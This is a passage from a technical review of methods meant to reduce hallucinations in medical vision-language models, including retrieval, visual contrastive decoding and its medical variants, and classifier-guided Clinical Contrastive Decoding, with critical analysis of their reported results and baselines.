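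These results may not extend to reports. A report gives a model many more chances to be misled than a yes-or-no answer does, and the model can copy whole sentences. MMed-RAG also had far fewer preference pairs for reports than for questions. *RULE* acknowledges that, with descriptive text, its tuning may improve the model's descriptions of medical facts but otherwise only moves the output away from the retrieved text. That would reduce copying of both true and false findings.

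MMed-RAG's cut-off rule is unlikely to solve the problem either, because it depends on similarity scores and always keeps the top report. With the retriever that Idoko and colleagues used, the top report described an abnormality for 15 of the 28 normal studies. MMed-RAG's own retriever may find better matches, since it was trained on radiology reports, but Xia and colleagues did not report how often it matches normal patients with abnormal cases.

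The benefits also vary with the underlying model, because a stronger model has less to gain from retrieved text and can still be misled by it. When Chen and colleagues applied MMed-RAG to Lingshu-7B, using their own store and retriever, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 76.3% on OMVQA-Rad but fell from 81.9% to 80.7% on one set of eye questions and from 80.8% to 79.1% on another.

A direct test would be to give MMed-RAG normal X-rays with abnormal reports in the prompt, then count the false findings and copied sentences in its output. Xia and colleagues scored the generated reports only by word overlap, so they could not have detected a sentence copied from another patient's report.

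## Can a change in decoding make the model rely on the image?

Changing the decoding can correct some wrong answers, but the experiments so far do not show that it does so by making the model rely on the image. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), the starting point for most of these methods, usually makes medical models less accurate than greedy decoding. Four newer methods designed for medical images beat greedy decoding in their developers' tests, but the main experiments do not test whether scores still rise when a random signal replaces the method's own.

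### How visual contrastive decoding works

Contrastive decoding combines the scores from two runs of a model. In VCD, one run uses the patient's image and the other uses a copy with random noise added. The noisy copy contains less visual detail, so the second run should depend more on patterns the model learned from text. VCD subtracts some of the second run's scores from the first run's, to make words less likely if the model would have favoured them whatever the image showed.

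Let z(w) be the logit of token w with the clean image and z′(w) its logit with the noisy one. The new logit is

z_new(w) = (1 + a) z(w) − a z′(w)

where a sets the strength of the correction. Rearranging gives z(w) + a [z(w) − z′(w)], so a token gains if the clean image raised its score and loses if the clean image lowered it.

Suppose a = 1 and the model has to choose between two words to describe the space around the lungs.

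| Token | Clean image | Noisy image | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "effusion" | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.2 = 1.8 |
| "clear" | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2 × 1.8 − 0.8 = 2.8 |

Greedy decoding picks "effusion" with the clean scores but "clear" with the new ones. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "effusion" would fall from 55% to 27%.

The calculation is the same whichever word is true. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lead of token A over token B changes by a(Δ_A − Δ_B), where Δ is a token's logit with the clean image minus its logit with the noisy one. VCD therefore helps only when noise lowers the true word's score by more than the false word's. If the patient in the example really had a small effusion, VCD would turn a correct answer into an omission, given the same scores.

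Subtraction can also promote absurd words. If "gallstone" had a logit of −1.0 with the clean image and −6.0 with the noisy one, its new score would be 4.0, the highest of all. VCD prevents this with a plausibility cut-off, which keeps a token only if

p(w) ≥ β × (probability of the most likely token)

The model computes both probabilities from the clean image, and β is usually 0.1. VCD therefore discards "gallstone", which is about 5% as likely as "effusion", and keeps "clear", which is 82% as likely.

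The cut-off also has its own effect when a model uses sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability. Sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token, and the cut-off removes many of these. Greedy decoding never picks them, so adding the cut-off alone does not change its output.

### OPERA, DoLa and PAI

Medical papers often compare VCD with three other general-purpose methods. Two of them, OPERA and PAI, act on attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each image or text token when it writes the next text token.

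*OPERA* (2023) lowers the score of a candidate answer when the model's attention concentrates on a few "summary" tokens instead of the image. If the pattern persists, the method goes back and chooses a different token.

DoLa compares predictions from an early layer and a late layer of the language model, and favours tokens that become more likely from the early layer to the late one. It assumes that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers, so it does not alter the image.

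PAI increases the model's attention to the image tokens. It also runs the model without the image and subtracts the resulting scores, much as VCD does with a noisy image.

### Methods designed for medical images

The four medical methods differ in where the second set of scores comes from and in what else they need. The gains below are for question answering, in percentage points over greedy decoding.

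| Method | Models | Extra input | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGS-Decoding | LLaVA-Med, CheXagent, MedGemma | None | 0.1 to 9.1 |
| Med-VCD | LLaVA-Med-1.5 | None | 4.6 to 13.7 |
| Anatomical region-guided decoding | Phi-3.5-Vision, after medical fine-tuning | A mask or box marking the relevant region | 0.8 to 8.7 |
| CMID | LLaVA-Med-1.5 | None | 1.4 to 5.2 |

The ranges are not directly comparable, because the papers used different questions and scores.

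### VGS-Decoding: a grounding score for each token

Kolli, Dukre and colleagues (2026), in *VGS-Decoding*, keep VCD's clean and noisy runs but combine them differently. If p is a token's probability with the clean image and p′ its probability with the noisy one, the visual grounding score is

VGS = (p − p′) / (p + p′)

The score ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if the token becomes less likely when noise hides the image, and negative if the token becomes more likely. The program then multiplies p by 1 + a × VGS, with a minimum multiplier of 0.01, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

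In the earlier example, with a = 1, "effusion" has a grounding score of −0.19 and "clear" has 0.39. "Clear" is still the most likely word, but its probability is 58%, compared with 73% under VCD. The multiplier cannot exceed 2 when a = 1, so "gallstone" would remain far less likely than "clear" even without a cut-off.

Kolli and colleagues tested three models on 451 questions from VQA-RAD and 13,121 from MIMIC-Diff-VQA, a set of chest X-ray questions that includes comparisons between scans. The scores combine accuracy on closed questions with the share of expected words that appear in open answers.

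| Model and test | Greedy | VCD | DoLa | VGS-Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, VQA-RAD | 53.6 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 57.8 |
| LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 35.4 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 39.9 |
| CheXagent, VQA-RAD | 49.2 | 47.8 | 47.6 | 50.1 |
| CheXagent, MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 57.8 | 53.4 | 55.0 | 57.9 |
| MedGemma, VQA-RAD | 56.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| MedGemma, MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 43.2 | 43.6 | 48.6 | 52.3 |

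VGS-Decoding has the highest score in every row, but it barely changes CheXagent, which its developers had already trained on MIMIC-CXR. MedGemma gains the most, including 8.2 points on VQA-RAD. But DoLa raises MedGemma's VQA-RAD score by 7.1 points without comparing two images, so much of the gain there may have little to do with visual grounding.

The score for open answers also does not penalise additions, so a hallucinated extra finding would not lower it. In the ablation, Kolli and colleagues credit 0.7 points to calculating the grounding score without using it to reweight the tokens. This is puzzling because that step should leave the output unchanged.

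### Med-VCD: contrast without a second full run

Running the model twice for every token takes about twice as long. *Med-VCD* (Mahdavi, Khodakaramimaghsoud and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of that extra time by reducing the number of tokens the model attends to and getting the second set of scores by a faster method.

First, the program ranks the tokens in the sequence by

(K·q)² + λP

Here K·q measures how relevant a token is to the next word, P measures how strongly it connects to the image tokens, and λ is 0.1. The program keeps the top 80% of tokens and merges the rest into clusters. Ranking by relevance alone would discard many image tokens, because most of the model's attention goes to text.

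To get contrasting scores, the program hides a random half of the image tokens and sends the rest straight to the model's output layer. It combines the contrasting scores with the model's usual scores using VCD's formula, with a = 0.3, and applies the plausibility cut-off. A separate adjustment reduces attention to tokens that receive a lot of it but carry little meaning.

The shortcut saves time but weakens the reasoning behind the contrast. VCD's second run is meant to reveal the model's language priors. With the shortcut, image tokens skip most of the language model, including the layers that contain those priors, so it is unclear what the subtraction removes.

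The report-writing results are encouraging because false findings, measured by CHAIR, and omissions both fell. On LLaVA-Med, CHAIR fell from 20.9% to 15.0% and recall rose from 25.2% to 32.7%. On LLaVA-Med-1.5, CHAIR fell from 19.7% to 17.1% and recall rose from 13.3% to 20.4%. Both models still missed at least two-thirds of the reference findings.

Without the contrastive step, CHAIR was 17.9% for LLaVA-Med and 17.8% for LLaVA-Med-1.5, so the step accounts for about half of the improvement in the first model and just over a quarter in the second. It also slowed LLaVA-Med from 35.8 to 30.9 tokens per second.

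Two other results are hard to explain. On IU-Xray reports, BLEU rose from 9.6 to 32.6, while ordinary beam search, which keeps several candidate answers as it generates, reached only 12.1. BLEU depends on matching the dataset's exact phrasing, which a model would not normally pick up from a change in decoding. In the ablation on LLaVA-Med-1.5, removing any one component cut RaTEScore from 40.8 to about 31, well below the unmodified model's 39.5. Independent replication of these results would be especially useful.

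### Anatomical region-guided decoding: showing the model where to look

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Anatomical Region-Guided Contrastive Decoding*, give the program a mask that marks the part of the image relevant to the question. An expert can draw the mask, or segmentation software can produce it by outlining organs automatically. The program converts the mask to the grid of image tokens and uses it in three places:

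- In the unguided run, it multiplies the region's image tokens by 0.01, which almost erases them.
- It triples the region's attention weights before rescaling them. A region that had 10% of the attention would then have 25%.
- It combines the guided and unguided runs as γ log p(guided) + (1 − γ) log p(unguided), with γ at about 1.5.

The last formula is the same as VCD's with a = γ − 1, except that the image in the second run is missing one chosen region instead of losing detail everywhere.

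Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Vision, a small general model, on medical questions. They then tested it with and without further fine-tuning on each dataset. OBScan is their own set of eye ultrasound questions, and MIMIC-Ext-VQA contains questions about chest X-rays.

| Dataset | General medical fine-tuning: greedy | With region guidance | Dataset-specific fine-tuning: greedy | With region guidance |
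|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-Ext-VQA | 47.2 | 50.8 | 69.3 | 78.0 |
| SLAKE | 50.0 | 55.1 | 82.3 | 83.1 |
| OBScan | 61.8 | 65.8 | 89.8 | 92.1 |

The first OBScan gain is ten more correct answers out of 254, and the percentages for the other datasets are also consistent with 254 questions each. Fine-tuning on each dataset helped far more than region guidance. The largest gain from guidance came after fine-tuning, so the two approaches may work best together.

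The comparison with greedy decoding is uneven because the mask contains information that the baseline does not receive. The MIMIC-Ext-VQA evaluation used only questions with an identifiable bounding box. The OBScan masks cover abnormalities such as vitreous opacity (clouding of the gel inside the eye) as well as normal structures. A mask over an abnormality reveals that the abnormality exists, which may be the answer to the question. In a hospital, a person or program would have to find the abnormality before it could be masked.

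### CMID: using the model's own attention as the mask

*CMID* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues) needs no outside mask because it uses the model's attention to decide which region matters. It combines the attention maps from all the language model's layers, giving more weight to layers whose attention is concentrated in a few places. It then marks all image tokens with above-average attention as the focus area.

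The program then calculates two more sets of scores, one with the focus area hidden and one with everything else hidden. Subtracting each set from the normal scores gives D_focus, the effect of hiding the focus area, and D_background, the effect of hiding the background. The new logit is

z_new = z + R (α D_focus − β D_background)

with α = 1 and β = 0.3. R is a reliability score between 0 and 1. It is high when hiding the focus area changes the model's predictions much more than hiding the background does.

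On LLaVA-Med-1.5, CMID improved on greedy decoding for both closed questions (accuracy) and open ones (recall of expected words).

| Test | Greedy | Beam search | VCD | CMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, open | 33.6 | 32.8 | 29.8 | 38.8 |
| VQA-RAD, closed | 62.9 | 65.1 | 62.5 | 66.9 |
| SLAKE, open | 43.7 | 41.9 | 40.8 | 46.6 |
| SLAKE, closed | 54.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| PathVQA (pathology), open | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
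| PathVQA (pathology), closed | 68.7 | 71.0 | 66.9 | 72.0 |

Beam search accounts for about half or more of CMID's gain on closed questions, where CMID scores 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than beam search. CMID also improved four other medical models. HuatuoGPT-Vision had the highest starting score on VQA-RAD but gained the least, 1.7 points, which conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' claim that stronger models gain more.

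CMID's main weakness is that it relies on the same attention it is meant to correct. If the model attends to the wrong part of an X-ray, CMID can reinforce the mistake. The reliability score measures how much the chosen region influences the answer, not whether the region contains the abnormality. Zhu and colleagues describe cases in which a poorly chosen region turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

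CMID takes only 12% longer per token than greedy decoding because it calculates the corrections once and reuses them. This works well for short answers, but in a full report, corrections based on the first word may not suit later sentences about other organs. The method still improved reports in a preliminary test on IU-Xray.

### The case against contrastive decoding

Critics of contrastive decoding argue that its gains on everyday photographs come from side effects. Most of the evidence comes from POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photo, in which half of the correct answers are "yes".

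*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), which introduced VCD, reported mixed results on one set of difficult questions. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.1% and its recall from 79.2% to 88.8%, but its precision fell from 73.2% to 70.8%. The model recognised more of the objects that were there, but a larger share of its "yes" answers were wrong.

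*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) found the same push towards "yes" under greedy decoding. On one POPE set, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, closer to the correct 50%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already said "yes" too often, VCD raised the share from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

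This seems to happen because noise makes the model answer "no" more often, so subtracting the noisy scores favours "yes". Yin and colleagues got a similar gain on the first set without this subtraction. Their rule, which changed close decisions to "yes", reached 89.6%, slightly better than VCD.

They also tested the plausibility cut-off by itself. In one example, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling would answer "yes" about one time in eleven. The cut-off removes "yes" because 8.8% is just under a tenth of 91.2%, which leaves the same answer as greedy decoding. With LLaVA-1.5, the cut-off alone produced almost all of VCD's gain over sampling on two of the three POPE sets, and a little over half on the third.

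*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined whether VCD's correction depends on whether the model is hallucinating. It used 3,710 POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered "yes", 257 of them wrongly. A useful correction would push the wrong answers towards "no" and leave the correct ones unchanged.

They measured this with AUC, the probability that the correction pushes a random wrong "yes" further towards "no" than a random correct one. VCD's AUC was 0.523, with a confidence interval that included 0.5, the value expected by chance. VCD pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes". Adding the best single constant to every question gave higher accuracy than VCD or the other two contrastive methods they tested.

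A result this close to chance could mean that the test is insensitive. To check, Bendre and colleagues added an artificial correction that did target the wrong answers, and the test gave it an AUC of 0.88. They could also detect effects 9 to 24 times smaller than the corrections the real methods made.

For captions, they measured the share that mentioned at least one object missing from the photo.

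| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD, with its cut-off | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

VCD did worse than its cut-off alone on all three models. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's correction with random noise of similar size on LLaVA-1.5, the rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. The noise was small, so this version was close to using the cut-off alone. The result mainly shows that VCD's correction added nothing useful, not that noise is a good remedy.

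Some contrastive methods may still help despite these findings. In the CONCOR tests, Chen and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 five possible objects for each of 2,000 photos and measured the scores before any cut-off. VCD's correction favoured the true object in only 41.6% of cases, compared with 98.3% for AvisC, which uses attention to build its second run. Tripling the strength of the correction lowered VCD's accuracy from 69.2% to 63.3% but raised AvisC's from 83.1% to 87.2%.

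The difference between runs with and without the image may still be a weak signal for free text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, used it to predict which words in 50 photo descriptions were hallucinated, with an AUC of 0.588. Entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, had an AUC of 0.380, which becomes 0.620 if the ranking is reversed. Entropy was therefore slightly more informative, although the paper says it performed worse.

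The signal also weakened as the text went on. For LLaVA-1.5, the average difference fell from 0.39 in the first half of a description to 0.07 in the second. If radiology reports behave the same way, these methods would have the weakest signal to use near the end of a report.

### Does the criticism apply to medical images?

None of the critics tested medical images or medical models, but other researchers' results suggest that the criticism of VCD applies to medicine. Besides the four papers on medical methods, *Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation* (Chang, Wang and Ma, 2026) compared VCD with greedy decoding on models fine-tuned to write reports.

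| Source | What it measured | Comparisons in which VCD scored below greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Kolli and colleagues | Overall question score | 5 of 6 |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | Accuracy on yes-or-no questions | 5 of 5 |
| Liang and colleagues | Overall question score | 1 of 6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Open and closed questions | 4 of 6 |
| Chang and colleagues | CheXbert score for reports | 4 of 4 |

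VCD lost 19 of these 27 comparisons, which are not independent because they overlap in models and datasets. Chang and colleagues list identical scores for VCD and another method on HuatuoGPT-Vision, which may be a copying error, but their LLaVA-Med results support the same conclusion. Kolli and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so the contrast, not sampling, caused the harm in their tests.

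AvisC's success with photographs does not carry over reliably to medical images either. It scored below greedy decoding on CheXbert in all four of Chang and colleagues' report tests. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it raised the score on open VQA-RAD questions from 33.6 to 37.9 but lowered it on open SLAKE questions from 43.7 to 41.2. A second run of the model that isolates its language habits when the input is a photograph may not do so with X-rays, where important signs can be faint and most images look alike.

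The criticism of the cut-off applies less to the newer medical methods, because all four papers include a greedy baseline. The methods' gains over that baseline cannot come from making sampling more like greedy decoding. Headline figures can still mislead. On eye images, Med-VCD raised LLaVA-Med-1.5's accuracy from 63.0% to 88.7%, but greedy decoding alone reached 82.5%.

A push towards "yes" is harder to rule out because the main results for the four methods do not include the share of "yes" answers. In medicine, such a push would produce more false findings when a question asks if a disease is present. Some models already have this bias, such as the LLaVA-Med version that answered "Yes" to every question in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues. A push in either direction could change such a model's accuracy without making it use the image any better.

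Random controls would help show whether these methods make the model rely on the image, and they would be easy to run. For VGS-Decoding, researchers could shuffle the grounding scores among the plausible tokens. For CMID and region-guided decoding, they could use a mask of the same size in a random place. Liang and colleagues ran the closest test in these papers, cropping each image to its center. This also gave a notable improvement on MIMIC-Ext-VQA, although less than region guidance did, so some of the benefit may come from removing the edges of the X-ray and not from finding the right anatomy. Clinical Contrastive Decoding, which takes its guidance from a disease classifier, does have a random-signal control.

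## What does guidance from a disease classifier add?

A disease classifier gives a report-writing model a second reading of the X-ray, which can help the model name findings it would otherwise miss. There is much less evidence that this guidance reduces false findings. The largest gains come from a test in which the model performed far below its published level.

The main example is Clinical Contrastive Decoding (CCD), which Zhang and colleagues published in the *Findings of ACL* in July 2026. It takes its signal from a separate network trained to recognise diseases, rather than from a noisy image as VCD does.

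### How CCD works

The default classifier is a DenseNet, a type of image-recognition network, from the public library TorchXRayVision. It gives each of 14 chest findings a score, s, between 0 and 1, and CCD uses these scores twice.

First, the program adds a line to the prompt that lists every finding with a score above 0.5, after the words "Attention to the following clinical instructions". The model then computes two sets of probabilities for each new token, one with the ordinary prompt and one with the extended prompt. If p is a token's probability with the ordinary prompt and p′ its probability with the extended one, the combined score is

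z₁ = (1 − α) log p + α log p′

The default α is 0.5, which averages the two log-probabilities. This is the same as taking √(p × p′) for every token and rescaling the results so they add up to 1.

Next, the program converts each classifier score to log-odds, with a cap in both directions:

b = log [s / (1 − s)], limited to the range from −log 10 to log 10

It adds part of b to the score of the tokens that name the finding:

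z₂ = z₁ + βb

The default β is also 0.5. (The paper writes this step as a weighted average of z₁ and z₁ + b, which gives the same result unless other decoding settings, such as a repetition penalty, alter z₁.)

Suppose "effusion" has a probability of 0.10 with the ordinary prompt and 0.40 with the extended one. The geometric mean of the two is √(0.10 × 0.40) = 0.20, which rescaling raises to 0.21 if all the other tokens are treated as a single alternative. If the classifier's score for effusion is 0.95, the log-odds are 2.94, which the cap reduces to 2.30. The second step multiplies the token's odds by e^(2.30/2), or about 3.2, which raises its probability from 0.21 to 0.46.

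CCD pushes the model towards the classifier's predictions, so its value depends on how often those predictions are right. Despite its name, it does not subtract one run from another, so the criticism that VCD's subtraction merely pushes answers towards "yes" does not directly apply to it.

### Can the second step correct the first?

The extended prompt and the log-odds step use the same classifier scores, although Zhang and colleagues describe the first as a way to reduce omissions and the second as a way to reduce false findings. Every finding in the extended prompt has a score above 0.5, so its log-odds are positive and the second step makes the model even more likely to report it. If the classifier wrongly detects edema, both steps of CCD push the model towards reporting it.

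The second step can suppress only findings that the classifier scores as unlikely, and it is slightly uncertain whether it suppresses even those. The paper applies the adjustment to "selected" labels, meaning those above 0.5. Taken literally, this rules out any negative adjustment, although the formula's lower limit suggests that the researchers intended some.

The adjustment also applies to a word regardless of the sentence around it. A low score for pneumothorax makes the word "pneumothorax" less likely even in the correct statement "no pneumothorax", and a high score for effusion makes "effusion" more likely even after "no". If the model writes "the heart is enlarged", an adjustment to "cardiomegaly" has no effect.

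The reasoning behind the cap is also questionable. Zhang and colleagues base it on likelihood ratios, which measure how much a test result should change the odds of a disease. Doctors often treat a ratio of 10 as strong evidence. But the log-odds of a classifier's score also depend on how common the disease is. Suppose a finding occurs in 2% of patients and the classifier correctly puts one patient's probability at 20%. The likelihood ratio is about 12, which is strong evidence, but CCD would halve the odds of the word that names the finding. This could make the model more likely to omit rare findings.

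### Results on MIMIC-CXR

The main test used MAIRA-2 and 2,461 MIMIC-CXR studies. The model received one frontal X-ray and no sections of the patient's report. Zhang and colleagues compared CCD with greedy decoding and eleven other training-free methods, four of which appear below. VISTA strengthens visual information inside the model. MARINE adds guidance about what the image contains, which in this test was a correct list of anatomical structures, such as the lungs and heart. Attn-Lens adjusts attention to the image.

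| Method | RadGraph-F1 | RaTEScore | CheXbert F1, five findings | CheXbert F1, 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 16.23 | 50.82 | 16.14 | 10.57 |
| VCD | 15.90 | 49.85 | 19.17 | 15.47 |
| VISTA | 6.43 | 38.94 | 26.28 | 15.82 |
| MARINE | 14.59 | 50.43 | 8.37 | 5.91 |
| Attn-Lens | 16.37 | 50.86 | 16.74 | 10.98 |
| CCD | 19.01 | 53.32 | 27.05 | 16.02 |

CCD raised RadGraph-F1 by 17% and five-finding CheXbert F1 by 68% in relative terms. It clearly led on RadGraph-F1 and RaTEScore, but VCD and VISTA came within 0.6 points of it on 14-category CheXbert F1. VISTA's RadGraph-F1 fell to 6.43, so a method can raise CheXbert F1 and still make the reports much worse.

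MARINE's result suggests that the disease labels matter more than having extra text in the prompt. A correct list of structures lowered all four scores. Nearly every chest X-ray shows those structures, so the list contained almost no information about the patient.

### Which step matters?

The ablations show that the two steps do different things.

| Version | ROUGE-L | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert F1, five findings | CheXbert F1, 14 categories |
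|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 19.57 | 16.23 | 16.14 | 10.57 |
| Extended prompt only | 20.73 | 18.78 | 21.02 | 11.47 |
| Log-odds only | 18.22 | 16.71 | 19.02 | 12.06 |
| Both steps | 20.70 | 19.01 | 27.05 | 16.02 |

The extended prompt alone accounts for about 92% of the gain in RadGraph-F1. On both CheXbert scores, the two steps together produce a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. One possible reason is that the extended prompt brings a finding close to being the model's first choice, and the log-odds then make it the first choice.

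Averaging the two runs may be unnecessary. With α = 1, the program uses only the extended prompt, and the five-finding F1 rises to 33.54, well above CCD's default, while RadGraph-F1 falls to 18.45. A simpler method would be to list the classifier's findings in the prompt and decode normally, with α = 1 and β = 0. The paper does not include that combination, so it is unclear how much CCD improves on simply changing the prompt.

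The cap makes little difference at its default setting. Removing it lowered the five-finding F1 from 27.05 to 26.21 and raised the 14-category F1 from 16.02 to 16.35. Tightening it to log 2 lowered the five-finding F1 to 22.20.

Zhang and colleagues ran these variations on the same test as the main comparison, and their default settings had the highest RadGraph-F1. The reported gain on that score is therefore probably slightly overstated, although most of the other settings also beat greedy decoding.

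CCD does not depend on one particular classifier. Replacing the DenseNet with MedSigLIP, a medical model that matches images to text, raised RadGraph-F1 slightly to 19.32 and the five-finding F1 to 27.42. MedSigLIP needs no training on the 14 labels. For each finding, the program compares how well the X-ray matches two descriptions, such as "a chest X-ray with Atelectasis" and "a chest X-ray with ...".

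### Why was the baseline so low?

MAIRA-2 did far worse in these tests than in its developers' own evaluation on the same number of MIMIC-CXR cases.

| Score | Bannur and colleagues, MAIRA-2 | Zhang and colleagues, greedy | Zhang and colleagues, CCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph-F1 | 34.6 | 16.2 | 19.0 |
| CheXbert F1, five findings | 59.1 pooled, 50.4 averaged | 16.1 | 27.1 |
| CheXbert F1, 14 categories | 58.1 pooled, 41.6 averaged | 10.6 | 16.0 |
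| ROUGE-L | 38.4 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| BLEU-4 | 23.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Even with CCD, the model closes only a small part of the gap. Missing inputs, such as earlier scans, explain some of the gap. When Bannur and colleagues withheld the earlier study and comparison section from the trained model, ROUGE-L fell from 38.4 to 27.3 and F1 averaged over 14 categories fell from 43.7 to 35.8. Withholding the side view and technique section had a smaller effect, lowering the same F1 measure from 38.8 to 35.2 among patients with a side view.

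Those losses are too small to explain a score of 10.6, although Bannur and colleagues did not withhold everything at once. MAIRA-2 also reached an averaged F1 of 37.2 on PadChest, which has no indication, technique or comparison sections.

Differences in scoring are unlikely to explain the rest of MAIRA-2's drop. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-Rad and Libra scored 54.5 and 51.8 on the 14 categories with greedy decoding, fairly close to their published pooled scores of 57.3 and 55.3. The way MAIRA-2 ran in these experiments probably caused most of the drop.

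The prompt is one possible cause. Microsoft Research's *Model Card for MAIRA-2* warns that changing the prompt is likely to degrade performance. Zhang and colleagues released code that uses an adapted copy of MAIRA-2. In the instructions, they describe this copy as suitable only for demonstration and direct users to the original weights and prompt format for accurate evaluation.

*MAIRA-2 (finetuned from Vicuna-7B, RAD-DINO)*, the page for the adapted copy, gives a prompt that fills missing sections with "None", whereas Bannur and colleagues used "N/A". The prompt also tells the model to compare the X-ray with an earlier image, even when it receives only one image. If the published experiments used this copy and prompt, the mismatch could have made MAIRA-2 write unusually poor reports.

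MAIRA-2's low baseline matters because a list of likely diseases helps most when a model misses nearly all of them. On LLaVA-Rad and Libra, CCD raised the five-finding F1 by less than one point. The large gains on MAIRA-2 may therefore show that a classifier can partly compensate for a model's poor configuration, which is less useful than improving a model that already works well.

### What random guidance reveals

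Zhang and colleagues also replaced the classifier's scores with random values.

| Score | Greedy | Random guidance | CCD | Share of CCD's gain that random guidance produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 49.56 | 51.57 | 51.62 | 98% |
| ROUGE-L | 19.57 | 20.04 | 20.70 | 42% |
| Temporal-F1 | 12.11 | 14.07 | 17.58 | 36% |
| RadGraph-F1 | 16.23 | 16.51 | 19.01 | 10% |
| CheXbert F1, five findings | 16.14 | 16.46 | 27.05 | 3% |
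| CheXbert F1, 14 categories | 10.57 | 10.29 | 16.02 | None |
| RaTEScore | 50.82 | 50.29 | 53.32 | None |

Very little of the BERTScore gain comes from correct information about the patient. Any list of diseases in the prompt may make MAIRA-2's text look more like a typical report. But random guidance barely changed the clinical scores, which is good evidence that CCD's clinical gains depend on what the classifier detects in the X-ray.

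Temporal-F1 measures agreement on words such as "stable" and "worsened". CCD raised it by 5.47 points, but the model received no earlier scan and the classifier scores only the current image, so the gain cannot come from comparing scans better. Some of it may come from words that matched by chance.

The control does not show that MAIRA-2 itself relies more on the image, because the model could copy the classifier's findings from the prompt without checking them. To test this, researchers could keep the classifier's scores but give MAIRA-2 a blank image or another patient's X-ray. If the reports' clinical scores stayed high, they would depend mostly on the classifier.

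Zhang and colleagues conclude that CCD falls back to the model's normal behaviour when the guidance is bad. The experiment is a weak test of this, because MAIRA-2's scores were already so low that bad guidance could not lower them much. It also used random errors, whereas a real classifier's errors tend to recur in similar patients and may be plausible enough to mislead the report model. Reversing the classifier's scores, so that 0.9 became 0.1, would be a harder test. Giving each patient another patient's scores would be more realistic, because it would keep the usual number and mix of findings.

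### Questions that the classifier cannot answer

Zhang and colleagues also tested CCD with LLaVA-Med on the Medical-CXR-VQA questions. Overall recall rose from 26.2% to 29.1%, but fell from 5.7% to 5.4% on questions about location and from 5.6% to 5.4% on questions about the type of abnormality. LLaVA-Med rarely gave the expected answer to either kind of question, with or without CCD.

The classifier has no information about where a finding is, and its 14 labels leave out many specific terms, such as scarring. Zhang and colleagues found that the extended prompt makes the model favour common, general words over the specific ones the question needs. In one example, the expected answer placed a flattened diaphragm in the "hemithorax" (one side of the chest), but CCD gave the vaguer "right side of the chest X-ray". Reducing α to 0.3 produced "right hemithorax", but the paper gives no overall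 score for that setting.

CCD also raised recall from 25.0% to 26.0% on questions about the X-ray view. Every image in this dataset is frontal, so Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that most findings appear on frontal images, not side views, cannot explain the gain. The questions are about whether the beam passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front. Hospitals often use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand, so a list of diseases may be a clue to the answer. If so, the model became more accurate on these questions without reading the image better.

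### What "training-free" leaves out

CCD leaves the report model's weights unchanged, but it needs a classifier already trained on many labelled X-rays. A hospital can download one for common chest findings but may have to train its own for a different body part or a rare disease. The region-guided decoding that Liang and colleagues propose similarly depends on an outside mask.

Zhang and colleagues describe CCD's default classifier as trained on MIMIC-CXR in their main text, but on CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, in their appendix. The released code uses the CheXpert version. If the experiments used the MIMIC-CXR version, CCD would have had help from a classifier already trained on images from the test hospital.

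The paper also does not report how accurate the classifier was alone. Comparing its 14 labels directly with those in the reference reports would measure this. If the classifier alone scored much higher than 27 on the five findings, the report model would be losing information the classifier gave it.

CheXbert F1 particularly favors CCD because it covers the same 14 categories that the classifier scores. CCD makes the words for those categories more or less likely, and the score measures whether the right categories appear in the report. The gains of 2.8 points in RadGraph-F1 and 2.5 points in RaTEScore are better evidence because those scores cover more of the report.

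None of these scores measures false findings separately, and no radiologist reviewed the reports. A model that starts with a five-finding F1 of 16 can improve a lot just by omitting fewer findings. Reporting CHAIR alongside recall would have shown whether the model also invented fewer findings.

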